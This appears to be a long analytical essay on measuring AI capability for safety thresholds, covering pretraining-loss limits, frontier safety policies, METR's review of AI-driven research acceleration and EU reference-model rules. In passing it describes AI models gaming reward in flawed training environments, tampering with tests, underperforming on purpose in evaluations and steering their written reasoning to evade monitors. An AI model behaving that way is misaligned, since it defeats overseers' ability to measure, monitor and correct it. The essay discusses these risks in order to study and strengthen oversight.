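Loss per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a 12-byte passage a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that the −ln p values of its tokens add up to 6.9. The loss is 2.3 if the tokeniser splits the passage into three tokens but 1.7 if it splits it into four, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens solves this, giving about 0.58 per byte, or 0.83 bits per byte, in both cases.

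The problem may affect OpenAI's figures. As thezvi notes, the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected its chart for this. If the new tokeniser produces longer tokens, the loss per token would rise even if the model predicted text equally well, and the chart would understate the progress between those models.

Microsoft has already compared its pretraining loss directly with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This was possible because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and had access to the test set, which most companies don't. For wider comparisons, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested bits per byte and new test sets. Without them, only the shapes of two companies' loss curves are comparable, as Kaplan pointed out when he published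 Anthropic's curve (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Measuring loss in bits per byte still requires choosing which text to test on. A model trained mostly on code may predict OpenAI's codebase better than a rival does but predict novels worse. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem. He left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because code is a poor test of models trained on other kinds of text. If the test set mixes code, novels and scientific papers, someone has to decide how much each counts, as with any average of benchmarks.

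Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. That is technically plausible. However, under a loss limit companies would gain by leaving material that resembles the test out of their training data, whereas they normally gain by including it. The third party would therefore have to keep the test set secret and vary its contents.

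### Finished systems in the wrong order

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the data and shared the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

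| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The rise was smaller across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses.

GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence against a loss limit. It has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3 on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, and any limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5. Loss is therefore not even an ordinal measure of finished systems' capabilities, and a threshold standard needs at least an ordinal measure.

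This result holds on both Anthropic's version of the index and the public one, where Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 a score of 147.1, close to Kaplan's figures. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A limit on pretraining loss would have missed much of that faster progress.

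### Does loss rank base models correctly?

Kaplan's figures are weaker evidence against loss if it is meant to rank only base models. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, three of the four models in the table should have nearly the same loss, and the differences between their scores come from later training. The table then contains only two base models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which had the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score, which is the expected order if loss ranks base models correctly, but one pair of models is very little evidence.

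In a controlled experiment, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models of different sizes from scratch, using the same corpus, tokeniser and model design, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on. So loss seems to rank base models well when they share a corpus, tokeniser and design. The experiment doesn't cover models from rival companies, which train on different text and use different designs.

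Anthropic's recent models fit the pattern too. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and on the capability index it scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. But nearly everything about these models improves over time, as thezvi says of OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics, so a correlation between loss and ability doesn't show that one causes the other.

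Like Zhang and colleagues' rankings after equal practice, a ranking of base models describes the models' potential, not the systems on sale. Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the line between pretraining and later training. A company that mixed reinforcement learning into pretraining, for example, could dispute which version of its model was the base model.

### A sevenfold acceleration

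In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses in OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities in a range of losses whose upper end is 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

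The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data. If the newer models had trained on much more code in the style of OpenAI's own, for instance, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI could check by testing the same models on several unrelated collections of text and seeing whether the bend appears in all of them.

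Even if the acceleration is real, it may have a more ordinary cause than AI speeding up its own development. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the first explanation to rule out is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of the most recent models.

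Much of the "seven times" also reflects how little OpenAI's base models improved before 2026. OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, in part because it kept reusing a base model. That flat trend doesn't measure what its researchers were learning in the meantime. If the recent fall in loss is mainly a delayed catch-up, it should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research, whereas an acceleration driven by AI could continue.

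Even a correct and lasting sevenfold change in loss would not be a sevenfold change in the growth of capability. One reason is that we don't know the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The table shows how much of the loss above that floor would be removed by two falls, under three guesses about the floor.

| Assumed lowest possible loss | Fall from 0.99 to 0.91 | Fall from 0.76 to 0.70 |
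|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 38% |

The second fall is smaller in every row, but if the floor is at 0.60, it removes nearly twice the share of the avoidable error. Pachocki similarly expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, equal falls in loss are not equal gains in capability, and capping the fall at, say, 0.05 a year would allow increasingly large leaps. He actually proposes a fixed limit tied to a safety milestone, which avoids this problem, but whoever chooses the limit still has to guess what will emerge just beyond it.

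### How companies might respond to a limit

Loss has been a reliable research tool partly because researchers wanted it low and had no reason to distort it. A limit would give companies a reason to report a high loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur.

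A much subtler change would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer makes it give one token in every 100 a probability of one in a million instead of a half. Each of those tokens adds about 13 to the total, so the average rises to 0.89. The model now appears roughly level with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, though it may be as useful as before. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways to raise the loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

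Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether its loss suddenly drops. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch flagrant cases. Other cases would be hard to classify. For good technical reasons, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps instead of continuing a text. The model's loss on ordinary prediction would be worse, and an auditor would have to decide whether that counted as cheating.

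A company that honestly complied with the limit could still put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan regards as dangerous in itself. A badly designed training environment can teach a model to earn reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic's tests also give some reason to think that better base models behave better. As pretraining gets larger, its automated misalignment score (lower is better) falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The trend is only suggestive, because it rests on four models and Kaplan cautions that the stronger ones are also more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

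However, limiting pretraining makes sense if the main worry is losing the ability to monitor AI systems, even if other capabilities keep growing. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out where a monitor can read it. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. He proposes making the monitoring models stronger in proportion, and thinks they can still catch specific misbehaviour such as tampering with tests.

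Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the pause finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused methods an overhang. If someone stole the methods, or if the companies dropped the limit, capability could jump quickly to around where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a rule that also restricts research on pretraining methods. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still more capable systems despite the limit.

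They still support Pachocki's proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, though his article doesn't say who would do this. They think a delay followed by a jump is worse than no delay only if the jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and that companies could amend a flawed standard after adopting it. This is persuasive if the loss limit is a first step, but less so if companies treat it as sufficient and put off rules on reinforcement learning.

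### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would combine several measures:

- capability benchmarks such as the ECI, applied after all training is finished
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors based inside the companies
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor

These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both men, and they would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But the index brings back the problems of scalarisation, including dependence on the choice of benchmarks and concentration on easily verified tasks. A developer can also lower a benchmark score on purpose by training a model to fail. Loss has the further advantage that a company can forecast it before pretraining, check it throughout the run and stop at the limit.

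The two approaches are compatible, since Pachocki asked for limits based on "other measurements" too. A rule could set separate conditions for the base model and the finished system, for example a loss below 0.89 or an AECI score above 145. GPT-4.5 would meet the first condition and o3 the second, so the rule would cover both without converting loss into index points.

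## How do capability thresholds written in words work?

AI developers' safety policies describe a dangerous ability in words and list the safeguards a model needs once it has that ability. They start from the harm a model could help someone do, which nobody can tell from a loss of 0.89 or an AECI score of 145. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.

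A threshold written in words doesn't need a scale, because a model either fits the description or doesn't. A threshold such as "able to help a novice make a biological weapon" also keeps its meaning after models reach the top score on a biology benchmark, when a limit stated as a score on that benchmark would be useless. The drawback is that someone has to decide whether a model fits the description, and so far developers mostly do this themselves.

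### Three companies' wording

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. One covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" produce and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A stricter threshold, for novel weapons, covers models that could replace a scarce kind of expert.

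Anthropic uses footnotes to define some of the vague words in the stricter threshold. "A small number" of specialists means hundreds, for example, and the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also compares the model's help with what a team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year matters because small increases compound. If Anthropic compared each model with the one before it, and each gave attackers 20 per cent more help, no single step would look significant, but five would multiply the help by about 2.5.

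OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

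Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In wording that dates from the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps attackers with modest resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the model, but also on how many people would attempt an attack and what other obstacles they face. This makes it partly a threshold for risk, so the same model could cross it in a year with many capable attackers but not in a year with few.

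### From the wording to a decision

A developer first writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what steps they would have to complete and which of those steps they can't manage today. The developer then chooses tests for the steps where AI would help most.

These tests are much better at ruling an ability out than at ruling it in. Suppose an attacker has to complete four difficult stages, and evaluators have a quiz about the first. If a model knows too little to pass the quiz, it can't guide a novice through that stage, so evaluators can rule the threat out. But a model that passes might still be useless for the other three stages, or for the practical skills that no quiz covers. To rule the ability in, evaluators would need evidence about the whole process, which is slow, expensive and sometimes too dangerous to collect.

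Ruling out a capability also requires that the model was trying. A refusal is not evidence of inability, as Harding and Sharadin's account of capability implies, so evaluators generally test versions of a model that they have trained not to refuse. They also have to consider whether the model deliberately underperformed.

Many models pass the quick tests for a dangerous ability, but nobody is sure that they could do the real thing. Whether a developer should add safeguards then depends on how much damage each possible mistake would do. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 50 times as much damage as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Developers rarely publish such a probability. When a company announces that it "cannot rule out" an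 ability, outsiders don't know whether it means a chance of 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

OpenAI went through these steps within days in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI said that this evidence, along with the incident involving Hugging Face, had made its work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent. OpenAI can release a model despite a Critical finding if it judges the safeguards sufficient, and it has since released GPT-6 Astra.

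At each company, insiders make the final judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, is made up of the company's leaders. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that build on early-warning tests and end with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes several of the latest changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

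### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic made the best-known decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, which added filters to stop the model from helping with biological and similar weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

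Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that compares what people can do with and without a model's help. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, plans written with that model scored about two and a half times as high as the control group's, and clearly higher than plans written with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic decided that this result was close enough to its levels of concern to justify the stricter safeguards.

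The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold, which concerns producing and using a weapon. The groups were also small, and "two and a half times" is a ratio of marks, with the same problems as any ratio of benchmark scores. If a control group averages 25 per cent, for instance, no model can show more than a fourfold uplift, however dangerous it is. A stricter marking scheme that lowered the control group's score would raise that maximum without changing anyone's ability.

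A more realistic trial gave a less worrying result. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. A large uplift on written tasks may therefore be smaller in laboratory work. However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in 2026.

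Testing those stronger models has not resolved the uncertainty. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it said that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its newer models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't convincing evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections and now promises to maintain or improve them. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do serious harm.

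Treating these models as dangerous seems right, because wrongly treating them as safe would be much worse than wrongly treating them as dangerous. But a correct decision about a threshold protects people only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not cover its contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security researcher, notes that the company retroactively gave this risk a worse rating after it found the gap.

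### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to a number than any other threshold in these policies. It concerns AI that can replace top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work. For AI research, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration".

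The policy defines a dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall capabilities, which Anthropic may either "observe or expect". Anthropic compares this rate with the one it would otherwise have expected, and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that means the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

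In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report, in which the central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

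In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

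Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings changed in the same way. In one that week, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, noted this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thought that Anthropic had already met it. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said in another filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for its next models and its current rate of progress. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

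The words "or expect" are useful in a warning, because a company that waits for proof of a doubling may already be using the models that caused it. But they also make the date when the threshold is crossed depend on a forecast that outsiders can't check. The public statement in August that the speed-up was below two may have been literally correct, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. It would have been more informative to say that the speed-up was about two and could be on either side of it.

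### What METR measured and what it judged

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the passages in which METR separates its empirical findings from its "subjective conclusions". The main finding is the estimate described earlier, that AECI scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

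The table sets this evidence against each part of the threshold.

| Part of the threshold | METR's evidence | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Double the rate of progress | AECI scores rising 1.9 times as fast | Measured, on the index's own scale |
| In overall capabilities | Results on tasks that are easy to specify and grade | Judgement about whether other abilities keep pace |
| Compared with the fastest earlier sustained rate | Anthropic's scores before October 2025 | Scores measured, choice of period judged |
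| Plausibly due in large part to automation | Compute records, interviews and staff polls | Mostly judged |
| Likely to lead to faster progress still | No clear bottleneck in the next 12 months | Judged, and METR was not confident |

The estimate's interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so even the measured part can't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2. According to Brinsa, the interval also leaves out uncertainty about which models to include. A slow period before late 2025 may have made the later rise look steeper than it was.

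Critics have read the same scores differently. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads a recent rise of 29 points a year from the trend line on METR's graph, which implies about 15 a year before. If 8 of the 29 points were a one-off gain, the remaining 21 would be only 1.4 times the old rate, which is also Ord's figure. dprkay redrew the graph with both a jump and a steeper slope afterwards, and got a new rate 1.63 times the old one.

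Another objection accepts that scores are rising faster but disputes the cause. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores sped up in a similar way a year later, so Anthropic may just have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

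METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, and judged that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. Rodriguez says a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. That argument doesn't answer nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster rate lasted too. A better reply is that the public scores are only part of the evidence. METR says private evidence made it take the finding more seriously, though readers can't judge how much weight that evidence deserves.

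This dispute is less decisive because the policy only requires automation to be a *plausible* cause of much of the doubling. METR's evidence easily meets that standard. It is more doubtful whether there was a doubling at all.

### Twice as fast on which scale?

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. In a normal year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and trains 3 times as efficiently, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, the developer would fit two such years into one, and its effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If progress were instead measured by the units of effective compute added, the fast year would have ten times as much progress as the normal year, because a developer starting from 1 unit would add 80 units rather than 8.

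The example sets a scale for effective compute, where equal multiplications count as equal progress. But the threshold is about capabilities, and the policy doesn't specify a capability index or which steps on it count as equal. METR used the AECI, whose step sizes depend on the curve the method assumes. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate from 1.9 to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

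Anthropic would be far below its threshold at 1.1 and far above it at 2.9, even though its models and their test results would be the same. Rodriguez notes that almost every version of METR's analysis still gave roughly a doubling. The result held across changes to the statistical methods, the benchmarks and the models included, so it isn't a fluke of one dataset. But it still depends on the scale, because all the versions that use the same curve also use the same definition of an equal step.

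The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even as models have started to solve famous open problems. If those solutions are the progress that matters, the AECI understates the speed-up in that field. Anthropic could make its threshold firmer by naming one version of one index and one curve, but the policy would then depend on that index even when people had good reason to think the index was wrong.

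### When the tests run out

Developers rely on judgement partly because their tests become less informative as models improve. In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models had begun to reach the top scores on its best task-based tests. Evaluators mainly lose evidence that a model lacks a capability when it reaches those scores. If a model fails a test that any automated researcher would pass, they can be fairly sure that it isn't one. They can't use the test to rule this out once the model passes, and a pass is only weak evidence that the model is an automated researcher.

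Anthropic has partly filled the gap by surveying employees who use the models. Its February report relied on that survey, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR also had reason to doubt such answers from a trial it ran in 2025. In that trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools and doesn't show how today's models affect programmers' speed, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work.

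By October 2026 staff who used Anthropic's best internal model were reporting, in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Twelve and 1.9 can both be right. If AI speeds up desk work 12-fold but everything else, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

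1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

where f is the share of the original time that went on desk work. If f is 55 per cent, the whole process is only about twice as fast. A survey of personal productivity therefore can't tell anyone whether the threshold has been crossed unless they also know f.

Anthropic has also built an R&D Automation Index, which grades its research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share at AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. The index bears more directly than a benchmark score on the first version of the threshold, replacing the research staff. People can also count a share of work, although someone still has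 to decide where each task begins and ends and which level it belongs to. The 26 per cent figure doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to replacing its research staff, because the last quarter of the work might well be much harder to automate than the first.

Expert judgement is most useful when others can examine the reasons for it, and here they mostly can't. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The second reason is a serious one for withholding evidence from competitors, but it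 doesn't apply to a public authority that can keep secrets.

### An agency and a waiting period

Anthropic concedes in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation along these lines in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A government agency would set the capability thresholds. Developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators based inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

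An agency would remove a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether it has crossed a threshold currently also pays for the safeguards if it has. The agency could also see the redacted evidence. But it would not have better tests, and it would face the same ambiguous cases. METR needed eleven weeks and extensive help from Anthropic's staff to examine one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October, so an agency working at METR's pace would often assess a model that the developer had already replaced.

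The waiting period is meant to deal with this, and METR's eleven weeks would fit within 90 days. At the recent rate of 29 AECI points a year, 60 to 90 days would bring about 5 to 7 points of progress, so the delay would be modest.

Its effect depends on how large a difference counts as "much stronger". Suppose the agency set it at 10 points on an index. A developer could put models with scores of 170, 179 and 188 to work one after another without ever having to wait, because each is only 9 points above the last. The agency could close this loophole by measuring from the last model that had gone through a wait, since the third model is 18 points above the first. It could also define the term in words, for example as a model that can complete kinds of research its predecessor could not. That would avoid the arguments about equal steps, but evaluators would then have to rule out the new ability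 before the developer put each model to work, using tests that the strongest models may already pass.

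## Can an existing system or human performance set the standard?

A rule about models "much stronger" than their predecessors uses an older model as its reference. Many other standards also depend on whether a system is more capable or more dangerous than an existing model, the tools people already use, or people themselves, so they don't have to state an amount. Evaluators can give the system and its reference the same test under the same conditions. If the test is too easy, both will score higher, and the comparison may still be right.

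An existing process can also serve as the standard where nobody can measure risk directly. Many organisations have made decisions for years without recording which were right. For such cases, *MARIA* (2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the existing process instead of with correct answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does this for assessing bids for contracts. Across 200 synthetic cases, decisions by a person working with AI were inconsistent 0.2 per cent less often than decisions by two people, and the paper concludes that the new process is no worse.

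The conclusion "no worse" is weaker than it sounds. Assessors can be consistent and still be wrong, and the test couldn't distinguish the two processes. In a sample of 200 cases, 0.2 per cent is less than one case. If both processes were inconsistent about 10 per cent of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of 6 percentage points in either direction between two samples of that size.

### The EU's reference models

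The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test a model for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. If this holds for every risk the developer has identified, it also doesn't have to update its report to regulators every six months.

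A model can serve as a reference for a particular risk if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think the risk unacceptable. The reference must also have either reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or gone through a full risk assessment. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
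- Its scores on quick benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A model that is weaker than the reference at most things but better at one doesn't qualify, because all the scores count. When two models can't be ranked, this rule leads to more testing, which is a safer mistake than too little. However, developers may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk, and they decide what is minor.

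Under a separate exemption in the Code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain nothing new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so a model that needs strong protection at release may be exempt a year later. However, the exemption doesn't specify what "inferior" means for a model that is worse overall but better at biology.

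### Risk on top of what already exists

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that only repeats facts about viruses found on Wikipedia has low marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

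To estimate marginal risk, an analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies had left out part of this analysis. In their own analysis, open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. The software finding is out of date because models have now found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

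Developers have since adopted the concept in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these policies are most valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But developers don't agree on what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models as baselines.

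*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI that uses the best closed models as the reference. An open-weight release that exceeds those models gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit. A release at the same level gets standardised tests, and one well below gets lighter measures.

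This concentrates effort where new dangers are likely to appear first. However, a model at the frontier this year may be well below it next year, so a developer could wait and then release it with lighter measures, even though the model's capabilities hadn't changed. Tse and colleagues limit this problem by keeping some absolute red lines. They also advise developers to check periodically whether small increases have added up.

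### When a rival releases first

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in some way. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

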